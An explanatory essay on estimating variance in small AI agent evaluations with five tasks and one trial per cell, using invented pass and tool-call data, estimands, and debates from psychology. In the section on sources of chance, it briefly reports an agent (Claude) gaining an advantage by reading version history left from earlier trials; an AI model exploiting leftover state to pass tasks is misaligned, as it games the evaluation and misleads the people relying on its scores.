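# Variance estimation for small agent-evaluation studies with one trial per cell and five tasks

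## The design: five tasks, one trial in each cell

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the state of its work, calls a tool (to run a command or edit a file, for example), reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. To compare agents, researchers and developers change one thing, such as the instructions, the model or the tools, and count how often each version succeeds on a set of tasks. Many of these experiments are small. A typical one runs two versions of the agent once each on a handful of tasks.

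Variance estimation is used to estimate how much a result would change if someone ran the study again. A study with only one trial in each cell provides very little information for this. Variance estimation came late to language model evaluation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) pointed out that these evaluations are experiments, and that people who write about them had mostly ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments.

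A task is one problem for the agent, with a rule for scoring the result. A condition is one version of whatever the experimenter varies. A cell is one combination of task and condition, and a trial, or run, is one complete attempt by the agent at that task under that condition. Five tasks and two conditions make ten cells, so one trial per cell makes ten runs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" and "trial" in the same way. It adds that testing an agent means testing the model together with the harness, the software that passes the model's tool calls to the outside world.

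### The running example

The data below are invented. An experimenter gives an agent five coding tasks. Condition A uses plain instructions, and condition B adds a line telling the agent to test its work before submitting. A 1 means the agent's code passed, and a 0 means it failed.

| Task (invented data) | A: pass | B: pass | A: tool calls | B: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
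| 2 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 49 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25 | 34 |

The mean is the sum divided by the count. For passes scored 1 and 0 it is simply the pass rate.

The variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Condition A's tool calls lie 13 below the mean, 5 above, 7 below, exactly on it, and 15 above. The squares of those distances add up to 468. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of values, gives a variance of 117. Dividing by 5 would give too small a variance on average, because the mean comes from the same five numbers. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 10.8 tool calls.

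That 10.8 mixes two kinds of spread. Some tasks need more calls than others, and the same task might take a different number of calls on a second try. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) could plot the two separately because it had ten trials of every task on each side of its comparison, while the invented study has only one.

The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate, such as the mean of 25, would have over many repetitions of the study. Nobody repeats a study many times, so researchers usually estimate the standard error from one data set. For the mean of n independent draws, it is the standard deviation of the draws divided by the square root of n, which here gives 10.8/√5, or about 4.8. That figure applies to repetitions with five new tasks as well as new runs, which may not be what the experimenter has in mind.

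Two more terms appear in almost every results table. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the method, because any single range either contains the true value or doesn't. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. For example, a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses with probability 11/1,024, so nine heads has a one-sided p-value of about 0.011, which is not the probability that the coin is fair.

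In these ten runs, the pass rate rose from 40% to 80% under B, and all five tasks took more tool calls, 9 more on average, a rise of 36%. "B doubles the pass rate" and "B makes agents use more tools" are broader claims about what the extra instruction does, which also cover runs that nobody has made. The other three tasks had the same result under both conditions, so the doubling depends entirely on tasks 2 and 3. If the agent had failed one of those two under B, the pass rate would have risen from 40% to 60%.

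### Why studies take this shape

Studies use five tasks and one trial per cell mostly because runs are expensive. In *RSIBench-Infra*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up the software that trains and serves large models, on as many as 32 chips at a time, with a budget of eight hours per run. The average run lasted between 3 hours 25 minutes and 6 hours 53 minutes, depending on the agent. They list between 493 million and 1.23 billion tokens per agent. Tokens are the word-pieces that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit of billing. They made one run for each pair of model and task. For groups with less hardware, they also offer a "Lite" set of five tasks that each need one chip.

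Less expensive tasks also take many hours in total. *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for agents on personal devices, ran 60 tasks in 32 configurations, and a single pass took about 440 device hours. One pass through MLE-Bench, where the agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), according to figures in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one very large programming task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. At that price, one trial of five tasks under two conditions would cost $26,000, and a second trial in every cell would add another $26,000.

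That explains the one trial, but the five tasks have more to do with people's time. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 24 original tasks, with an AI coding assistant helping to write the task code and scorers. Each task needed its own simulated world, tools, scorer and reference solution, plus four to ten deliberately wrong solutions (147 in total) that the scorer had to reject. Four reviewers then looked for loopholes. Less careful work can leave many tasks defective. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks.

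Someone also has to read what the agents did. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts, the full records of runs, but acknowledges that this is slow and doesn't scale. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which agents worked on only two research questions, for up to six days, and the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs.

There is also a statistical reason to run one trial per task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that, with a budget of ten runs, more tasks with fewer trials each give a steadier average over a kind of task than fewer tasks with more trials. One trial per task can therefore be sensible when the budget is small, but it doesn't directly show how much a single cell would vary.

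A small set of tasks can also be enough early in an agent's development. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have large, obvious effects. Five tasks is well short of that, and the reasoning applies only if the effect is large, which is usually what the experimenter is trying to find out.

The invented study's exact design appears in published work. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) includes a pilot of five tasks and two conditions; its full experiment ran each of 97 tasks once per condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks, at first with no repeats. One configuration led by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on one task. If the overall score is a plain average of the five, that task accounts for more than the whole lead,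 and the other configuration scored slightly higher on the remaining four combined. The experimenter then ran everything three more times.

Much larger studies also lack repeated trials. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. They say they could not measure how much the agents vary by chance because they had only one run per agent and task. Zhu and colleagues collected 1,080 runs but also never repeated a task under identical conditions.

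### Where chance enters a run

Two runs of the same agent on the same task under the same condition often differ, for several reasons. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a single run as one draw from the range of things the agent might do.

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent's run contains thousands of these picks, and an early one can affect everything after it. For example, the agent may open a different file first, reach a different diagnosis of the bug, and write a different fix. Loose wording in the task increases this variation because the agent may interpret it differently from one run to the next.

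Experimenters can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Outputs from commercial services still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other customers' requests can therefore change the results slightly, and a slight change is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of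 GPUs also affect the output.

Zhu and colleagues fixed the seed, the number that starts the random generator, but repeated eleven runs by mistake when transferring work between rented machines. The three pairs that stayed on the same machine matched token for token, while the eight pairs split between two versions of the GPU driver all diverged. In five of those eight, the two runs differed in either the score or the record of whether the agent had received a mid-task correction. Even when a fixed seed works, it doesn't remove the variation, because it only reproduces one of the possible runs and another seed would have produced a different one.

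The environment the agent runs in also adds random variation. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the system killed a run as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, so a brief spike could end an attempt that was going well. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% with this strict limit to 0.5% with no limit. The limit is the same for every run, but whether a particular run exceeds it is partly chance. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service, but did not measure the effect.

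Accidents like these can affect several runs at once. If the experimenter does all the A runs on Monday and all the B runs on Tuesday, a slowdown on Tuesday looks just like an effect of condition B. Leftover files can also link runs. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history from earlier trials.

Time limits can turn small delays into failures. During one of the runs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the laptop went to sleep because someone closed its lid. One request to the model therefore took 3,228 seconds, although the model was working for only 811 of them. The limit was 3,710 seconds, so another eight or nine minutes of sleep would have cut the request off. The makers of Terminal-Bench reset the time and memory limits in version 4.0, and they count the drop in timeouts and errors as a reduction in noise.

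The last source of run-to-run variance is scoring. A language model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same code, whereas a fixed set of software tests normally won't. A scoring rule that is wrong causes a different problem. Anthropic describes a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". An error like that recurs on every run, so it lowers the score without adding run-to-run variance. Reading the transcript would expose it, but repeating the trial would not. In the invented data, the agent fails task 5 under both conditions, and two zeros look the same whether the task is hard, the scorer is broken or the agent was unlucky twice.

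## Whether the claim is about these five tasks or about tasks like them

The standard error of 4.8 tool calls in the invented study estimates how much the mean would vary if the study were repeated with five new tasks. The mean of 25 would probably vary less if the agent were rerun on the same tasks. Rerunning the same tasks suits a claim about these five tasks, while using new ones suits a claim about tasks like them.

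Statisticians call the exact quantity that a researcher wants to estimate the estimand. Suppose the agent could attempt each task endlessly. Its pass rate on task 1 would settle at some value under condition A, written p₁A, and at another under B, written p₁B. If the claim is about fixed tasks, the estimand is the average difference over the five tasks in the table:

(1/5) × [(p₁B − p₁A) + (p₂B − p₂A) + … + (p₅B − p₅A)]

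If the claim is about a population of tasks, the estimand is the average of the same difference over all tasks in that population, and the five tasks are treated as a random sample from it. The observed rise of 0.4 is the natural estimate of both this average and the average over the five tasks alone, so it is easy to overlook the choice between them.

The mean of 25 calls has no defined standard error until someone chooses whether the estimand is the mean for these five tasks or for tasks like them. Suppose that under condition A the agent always makes exactly 12 calls on task 1, 30 on task 2, and some fixed number on each of the others. Every rerun of the five tasks then gives a mean of exactly 25, so the standard error for the fixed tasks is zero. Five new tasks would still give a different mean, and 4.8 is still the estimate of how far it typically moves. Now suppose instead that every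 task takes 25 calls on average, and that the spread from 12 to 40 is chance variation between runs. Rerunning the old tasks would then move the mean as much as switching to new ones, and 4.8 would estimate both standard errors. The recorded runs are consistent with both cases, so they can't show whether the two standard errors differ.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case. If a model always solves half of a benchmark's 100 problems and never solves the other half, it scores exactly 50% every time, but the usual formula still gives a standard error of 5 percentage points.

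Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs with one prompt as independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99.

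Zhou and colleagues point out that single runs are enough to calculate an interval for new problems, but an interval for the fixed problems needs repeated runs. A study with one trial per cell can therefore report a standard error only for the broader claim, about tasks like these five, and only if the five are a random sample of such tasks.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), names the two targets. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in it. They compared ways of estimating both on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench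 Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

The institute's own summary, NIST's *New Report*, explains what happens when an analyst takes the simple average and calculates its standard error in the same way as the 4.8. For generalized accuracy this method produces valid intervals, which more trials per question can make narrower. For benchmark accuracy the intervals are too wide, because they include the luck of which questions the benchmark contains, and a rerun of the same benchmark involves no such luck. (A mixed model, which describes questions and runs in a single equation, gave still narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, at the price of more assumptions.)

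The choice can change a study's conclusion. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The choice can also change which of two scores is more certain. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", a group of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", where the model judges whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent across repeated trials of the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. With equal numbers of questions and many trials of each, the table score would therefore vary less if the same questions were rerun, but it would be a less certain estimate of performance on new questions.

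These are question-and-answer benchmarks with far more than five tasks, and they don't involve agents. The distinction still applies to agents, because it depends only on what would change if the study were repeated. It is less clear whether the simple-average interval is also valid for five tasks, because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is very rough.

### When five tasks count as a random sample

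Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets an analyst study the skill behind the questions as well as the questions themselves. Most readers care about the skill, since someone buying a coding agent wants it to fix bugs that haven't been fixed yet.

Written out in steps, the argument for treating the tasks as a sample goes like this:

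1. There is a wider set of tasks that the claim is about.
2. The experimenter drew the five tasks from that set at random, so a task's chance of selection did not depend on how the agent would do on it.
3. The draws were independent, so picking one task did not make a similar one more likely.
4. The variance among the five results therefore estimates, without bias, the variance of single results across the whole set, and dividing it by five gives the squared standard error of the mean.

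Step 4 is arithmetic, so it holds if the three premises do. Even large benchmarks rarely satisfy them exactly. For example, Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from the practice site LeetCode, and they acknowledge that this is a complete count of one period rather than a random sample from a larger population. They call the super-population reading of their data an idealisation.

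Five tasks that someone chose by hand are further from the ideal. How much further depends on why the experimenter chose them.

If the experimenter chose the five tasks because they were interesting, the first premise is doubtful, because nobody can say which tasks belong to the set. A colleague who looked for five other interesting tasks would choose a different kind of task.

An experimenter who chooses tasks that are easy to score can at least define the set, for example as coding tasks that come with automated tests, and limit the claim to it. But the set may still favour one condition. In the invented study, condition B tells the agent to test its work, and tasks that are easy for the experimenter to test are probably also easy for the agent to test. This selection rule would exclude a task such as making a confusing settings page clearer, where the instruction to test might make no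 difference.

Choosing tasks that are likely to show the effect violates the second premise. Suppose there are 100 coding tasks, and the extra instruction turns a certain failure into a certain pass on 20 of them and makes no difference on the other 80. The true average effect is 0.2. The experimenter reasonably guesses that the instruction will help most on tasks with a hidden edge case, finds 40 such tasks, and picks five of them at random. If all 20 helpful cases are among the 40, the expected result is 0.5. The standard error doesn't account for this difference, and adding tasks chosen in the same way only brings the estimate closer to 0.5. The experimenter could still make an honest claim about tasks with hidden edge cases, which might be useful.

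*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper on experiments with spoken words, groups the choice of test items with other flexible decisions that researchers blame for false positives, such as when to stop collecting data. Even when the choice is honest, the spread across tasks partly reflects how the experimenter chose them. Picking one easy task, one very hard one and three in between for variety probably makes the spread larger than a random draw would, while picking five similar tasks makes it smaller.

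The third premise fails when the tasks are related to each other. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled after accounting for the shared passages. Five bugs from the same code repository may have an effective sample size closer to one than to five.

No check on the results will show whether the premises hold. The same problem arises with much more data. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings from 2.6 million US census records. The conventional method, which suits a small sample from an unlimited population of states, gave a standard error of 0.0269. Their own method, which accounts for the data already covering every state, gave 0.0035. In their framework, the data contain no information about whether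 to adjust for how the clusters (here, states) came into the sample, so the researcher has to know that from another source.

Sometimes a claim is only about the fixed tasks. If a company's agent does the same five maintenance jobs every night, there is no wider set of tasks to consider. Ye puts published benchmarks in this category, along with comparisons of two models on the same problems. Miller treats the problems in such comparisons as a sample from a super-population, so the two disagree about one of the most common uses of a benchmark. Ye's approach fits a leaderboard's scores, but most conclusions people draw from those scores are about a wider set of tasks, which fits Miller's approach.

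Hand-picked tasks can also show that an effect exists. If repeated runs showed that B reliably helps on tasks 2 and 3, then B helps on some tasks, regardless of how the experimenter found them. The runs would not show how common such tasks are.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether results from one set of words or pictures apply to others like them. Suppose fifty people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and the verbs take longer. If two of the verbs are rare words, another fifty people will be slow on them too, and adding readers will make the result look more certain, even though ten other verbs might show no difference. Runs in an agent study correspond to the readers, so repeating the same five tasks a hundred times would not show whether the result holds for other tasks.

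In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark objected that researchers analysed their data as though they had sampled the people but not the words, then drew conclusions about language in general. Clark's research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

Simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, supported the warning. The usual tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. But Clark's remedy, a test that allows for the sampling of both people and words, was very conservative when the words differed little from one another, so it would miss real effects.

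Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, complained that researchers had widely misunderstood both the problem and the remedy. If experimenters match the words carefully across conditions, or use the same words in both, much of the bias Clark worried about goes away. The invented agent study uses the same five tasks under A and B, so B can't win just by getting easier tasks, but this doesn't make the five tasks representative of others like them.

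The habit survived in other parts of psychology. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, describe studies of racial attitudes that show people photographs of particular Black and white faces. The faces stand for whole categories, but researchers seldom allowed for the fact that they could have used other faces. Treating stimuli as a sample has since become standard advice. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes a study's stimuli as a random sample of those the researchers could have presented. This is an assumption, since researchers usually choose their stimuli much as the experimenter above chose tasks.

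In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Tal Yarkoni widened the complaint, arguing that a claim in words and the statistics behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in psychology they often don't. A typical example is the claim that "cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments", based on one group of people rating one set of short stories after seeing one set of words.

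Daniel Lakens, a reviewer of the paper, objected that scientists don't generalise from data in this way. They start with a hypothesis, derive a prediction and test it. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, replied that a successful prediction doesn't prove the hypothesis, because other things could have produced the same result. Applied to agents, the faulty argument would be that telling them to test their work helps in general, because that hypothesis predicts B will beat A, and B did. But B could also have won because the experimenter picked tasks with bugs that are easy to catch. Yarkoni's argument is stronger because, to rule that out, the experimenter needs some reason to think the five tasks resemble the rest, which is the generalisation Lakens hoped to avoid.

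Lakens and two co-authors made a different objection in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). Yarkoni's approach requires a universe of all the ways to study a concept, which they consider "impossible to define". The set of "tasks like these" is also impossible to define, so the objection is a fair criticism of Miller's super-population. But it doesn't justify the broad claim, which would still be about an undefined set and would also have no standard error.

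A third reply is more useful to someone with five tasks. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (Donkin and colleagues, 2021) argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that collecting more cases doesn't produce such a theory. Suppose the transcripts of tasks 2 and 3 show that under B the agent wrote a test, saw it fail and fixed the bug, while under A it submitted code with the same bug without noticing. That would be a reason to expect the instruction to help wherever the agent can write a test that catches its mistake. Such an argument from mechanism can be good even when the sampling is poor, but with one transcript per cell it is easy to mistake a lucky run for a mechanism.

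In a blog post, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman is more pessimistic than Yarkoni and doubts that many observed relationships hold even in the situations where researchers observed them. A study with one trial per cell could have this problem. Even the narrower claim that "B helps on these five tasks" is about what the agent would do on average, and the experimenter saw each task only once under each condition.

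The tasks are also only one of the things an experimenter holds fixed. *CodeLift* (2026), which describes a way of training coding models, is unusually explicit about what its intervals cover. They include variation across issues (the software problems the models had to solve), but hold the trained models and their sampled attempts fixed. Each main model was trained once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. An experimenter with five tasks can likewise state that the intervals hold the model, the harness and the wording of condition B fixed.

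### Replacing all five tasks

A reader can usually work out which estimand a conclusion needs by asking whether it would survive if someone replaced all five tasks.

"The agent passed two of these five tasks under A and four under B, in one run each" records what happened on these five tasks only, so it needs no standard error. "B raises the agent's chance of passing these five tasks" is also about only these tasks, but it covers runs that nobody has made, so its uncertainty depends on run-to-run variance.

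If "B doubles the pass rate" is a claim about tasks like these five, it must also hold for five new ones, and there is little reason to think it would. The rate can't rise if the agent already passes all five new tasks reliably under A, and the extra line in B probably won't help if they are all far too hard. The doubling depends on how many tasks fall between these extremes, and in a hand-picked set the experimenter chose that number, knowingly or not.

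The claim that B makes the agent use more tool calls is better supported. The number of calls rose on all five tasks, by between 4 and 13, and the obvious reason is that running tests takes calls. It would probably rise on five new tasks too, but the increase might not be 36%, because that figure depends on how long the tasks are and how much there is to test.

An experimenter can also actually replace the five tasks, or at least prepare to, by writing down the rule used to pick them and giving it to a colleague who hasn't seen the results. If the colleague can use the rule to find five more tasks, the rule defines a population, and the conclusion can refer to that population. If the rule is only that the tasks seemed interesting, the conclusion should name the five tasks instead.

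## Why one trial per cell cannot separate run noise from task differences

A claim about the five tasks needs the run-to-run variance, and a claim about tasks like them needs the differences between tasks as well. The ten runs of the invented study contain both, but mixed together. To see where the mixing happens, it helps to split one result into parts:

result = overall mean + condition + task + task-by-condition interaction + run noise

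The condition term is the difference between the average for A or B across the tasks and the overall mean. The task term is the difference between a task's average across the two conditions and the overall mean. The interaction is the further adjustment to a cell's expected score because the effect of the condition differs from task to task. Run noise is the difference between the score from the cell's single attempt and the average score over infinitely many attempts in that cell.

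The run on task 3 under condition A took 18 tool calls. The ten runs average 29.5 calls, condition A is 4.5 below that average, and task 3 is 9.5 below it. Together these figures predict 15.5 calls, 2.5 fewer than the run took. The difference may be interaction, if the agent always needs about 18 calls here because the instruction to test adds less work on this task than on the others. It may instead be run noise, if the agent usually needs 15 or 16 calls and took a wrong turn this time. It could even combine an interaction of 10 with noise of −7.5. In every cell, interaction and noise appear only as a sum, and adding more tasks doesn't help because each new task brings its own unknown interaction.

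Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data would determine it without further assumptions. With one trial per cell, the variance of the sum of interaction and noise is identified, but not how much of it comes from each.

Counting degrees of freedom, the independent pieces of information in the data, leads to the same conclusion. The ten results provide ten degrees of freedom. The overall mean uses one, the difference between the conditions one, the differences between the tasks four, and the interaction the remaining four. Franck and Osborne (2016) explain in *Exploring Interaction Effects in Two-Factor Studies using the hiddenf Package in R* that this leaves none for estimating the error, so analysts sometimes assume there is no interaction because they have no other way to proceed. A second run in each cell would make it possible to estimate the error, because two runs in the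 same cell share the same mean, condition, task and interaction terms and so differ only by noise.

### Miller's decomposition

With only one condition, there is even less to work with, because the task term merges with the noise too. Miller writes the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the agent's average over endless attempts at that question and ε is the luck of this attempt. If the n questions are a random sample, the variance of the mean score is

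Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is the variance between tasks, and E[σ²] is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. One run per task is enough to estimate their sum, but very different agents can have the same sum. The three agents below all pass half of a large set of tasks.

| Agent | Var(x) | E[σ²] | Sum | Standard error if the same five tasks are rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
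| Passes every task with probability 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.22 |
| Pass probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | about 0.18 |
| Always passes half the tasks, never the others | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

With five new tasks each time, all three have a standard error of 0.22.

The middle row is Miller's example, given with a warning about temperature. Suppose the questions are true-or-false. At a temperature of zero, the model always passes a question it used to get right 70% of the time and always fails one it used to get right 30% of the time. This turns the agent in the middle row into the one in the last row. The run noise falls to zero and the task-to-task variance triples, but their sum is still 1/4.

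*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example with real models. Comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, had about the same total variance at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of that variance came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from run noise at 0.8. A single run per question would have shown only the total.

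The formulas for estimating run noise and task differences separately also fail with one run per question. Wang's estimators include a correction that divides by K − 1, where K is the number of runs per question, so when K = 1 they involve zero divided by zero. Miller estimates both quantities from earlier data with many runs per question.

### Two agents that expect three passes out of five

Suppose one agent passes every task with probability 0.6. Another always passes tasks 1, 3 and 4 and always fails tasks 2 and 5. On average, each passes three of the five tasks.

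Consider two agents run on the same five tasks. The first has a 0.6 chance of passing each task, and the second always passes the same three and fails the other two. Across reruns, the second agent always scores 0.6, while the first agent's score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 0.22. The first agent passes exactly three tasks in only 35% of reruns, two or fewer in 32%, and four or five in 34%. With a single run each, both agents can produce the same record of pass, fail, pass, pass, fail.

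If runs are independent, an agent that passes three of five tasks on average has the noisiest pass rate when its chance of passing is 0.6 on every task. Its results are more predictable when some tasks have a higher chance and others a lower one. The standard deviation of the pass rate over reruns is therefore between 0 and 0.22, and one run per task doesn't narrow that range.

The record isn't evidence for the steady agent, even though that agent produces it every time and the other agent produces exactly this record only 3.5% of the time. Five tasks have 32 possible records, and for each of them one can describe a steady agent that would have produced it with certainty, so a perfect fit is available whatever the results are.

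*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) models pass/fail results by drawing each task's success probability p from a Beta distribution, Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). The mean is θ, and d controls the spread. When d is large, every task's p is close to θ, and when d is small, most tasks are nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. The short proof below shows that single trials carry no information about d.

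1. On a task with success probability p, a trial passes with probability p.
2. The experimenter doesn't know p. Averaged over all the tasks that might have come up, the chance of a pass is the mean of p, which is θ.
3. A trial has only two outcomes, so the chance of a failure is 1 − θ. Nothing else remains to describe, and the result is a Bernoulli(θ) variable, a coin toss that lands heads with probability θ.
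4. For n independent tasks with one trial each, a particular sequence with k passes has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The spread d doesn't appear in it.

Agents with very different values of d are therefore equally likely to produce any given data set, so no method can tell them apart, however many tasks there are. The shape of the Beta distribution doesn't matter, since the proof uses only its mean.

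A second trial of each task makes it possible to separate run noise from task differences. The chance of passing both trials is the mean of p², which is θ² + θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). With θ at 0.6, this chance is close to 0.36 if all tasks are alike and close to 0.60 if every task is a certain pass or a certain failure.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the general rule that, with t trials per unit, the data carry no information beyond the first t moments of the success probabilities, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. One trial per unit therefore reveals only the average success probability. The paper illustrates what a second trial adds with a large collection of coins, each tossed twice. If about a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and the rest land one of each, nearly all must be close to fair.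 If the coins differed much, more of them would have landed the same way twice. With only one toss per coin, half heads and half tails would fit both a collection of fair coins and an even mix of two-headed and two-tailed ones.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace this problem to F. M. Lord's work in the 1960s on psychological tests in which many people each answered only a few questions. They also note that with few trials, many different distributions of success rates can fit the data equally well. A second trial per task would therefore show how large the spread in success rates is, but not the full shape of the distribution.

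Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with two agent evaluations that both give 73% accuracy but have intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.66 and 0.30. For agents, the ICC is the share of total variance that lies between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. For pass/fail results, the total variance in both evaluations is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. The run-to-run variance is therefore 0.067 in the first and 0.138 in the second, about twice as much, but one run of each task would not show this difference.

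### What the five differences show

The tool calls provide much more information because the study ran every task under both conditions. Subtracting A from B on the same task cancels the overall mean and the task term, leaving the effect of the condition plus any interaction and run noise in the two cells.

The differences are 8, 11, 4, 13 and 9, with a mean of 9. Their squared deviations from the mean sum to 46, so the variance is 46/4 = 11.5 and the standard deviation is 3.39. Each difference contains the noise of two runs, so the variance per run is half of 11.5, or 5.75. Fitting the model from the start of this section without the interaction gives the same number. The squares of its ten residuals, such as the 2.5 on task 3, sum to 23, and dividing by the four remaining degrees of freedom gives 5.75. This is the residual mean square, which estimates run noise and interaction together.

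The spread of the differences reflects both interactions and noise. A claim about tasks like these has to account for both, because five new tasks would bring new interactions as well as new noise. The standard error of the mean difference is 3.39/√5, or about 1.5 calls.

For the five fixed tasks, 1.5 is probably too large. Only the noise changes in a rerun, so the squared standard error should be

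(noise variance of a difference) / 5

What the usual calculation gives, on average over many studies, is

(noise variance of a difference + variance of the true differences between tasks) / 5

The extra term can't be negative, so on average the calculation overestimates the variance, or gets it exactly right if the true effect is the same on every task. With only five differences, an individual estimate can still be too small by chance.

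Field experiments have a similar asymmetry. In *Matched-Pair Cluster-Randomized Design*, Imai, King and Nall (2007) consider studies that pair similar groups of people, such as villages, and randomly assign one group in each pair to treatment. They list the variance of the estimated effect as identified if the pairs are a sample from a population, but not if the claim is about those pairs alone. The missing information is slightly different there because no village is observed both with and without the treatment. An agent can attempt the same task under both conditions, but one run per cell shows only one of its possible results in each.

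#### How large the run noise could be

Having two conditions also separates most of the differences between tasks from run noise. Tasks that took many calls under A took many under B too. The covariance, which measures how far the call counts under A and B rise and fall together, is 131.5. As Miller notes, the noise in one model's run is unrelated to the noise in another's, so a covariance like this comes from the expected results. Its square root, about 11.5 calls, is a rough estimate of how much the tasks differ in ways that A and B share. The task differences that A and B don't share stay mixed with run noise.

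Ruling out pure chance as the source of the standard deviation of 10.8 under A (a variance of about 117) requires the differences between conditions as well as the runs under A. If chance made runs vary that much under both conditions, the differences would have a variance of about 2 × 117 = 234, but the observed variance is 11.5. With normally distributed noise, a variance this low would occur in fewer than one study in 200.

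The same reasoning gives an upper bound. Suppose the noise is normal with the same variance in every cell. Without interaction, the residual sum of squares divided by the run-to-run variance follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which falls below 0.484 only 2.5% of the time. The residual sum of squares is 23, so with 97.5% confidence the run-to-run variance is at most 23/0.484 = 47.5, and the standard deviation is at most about 6.9 calls. The bound still holds with interaction, which tends to increase the sum of squares and make the bound looser. There is no lower bound above zero, because interaction could account for all the spread in the differences.

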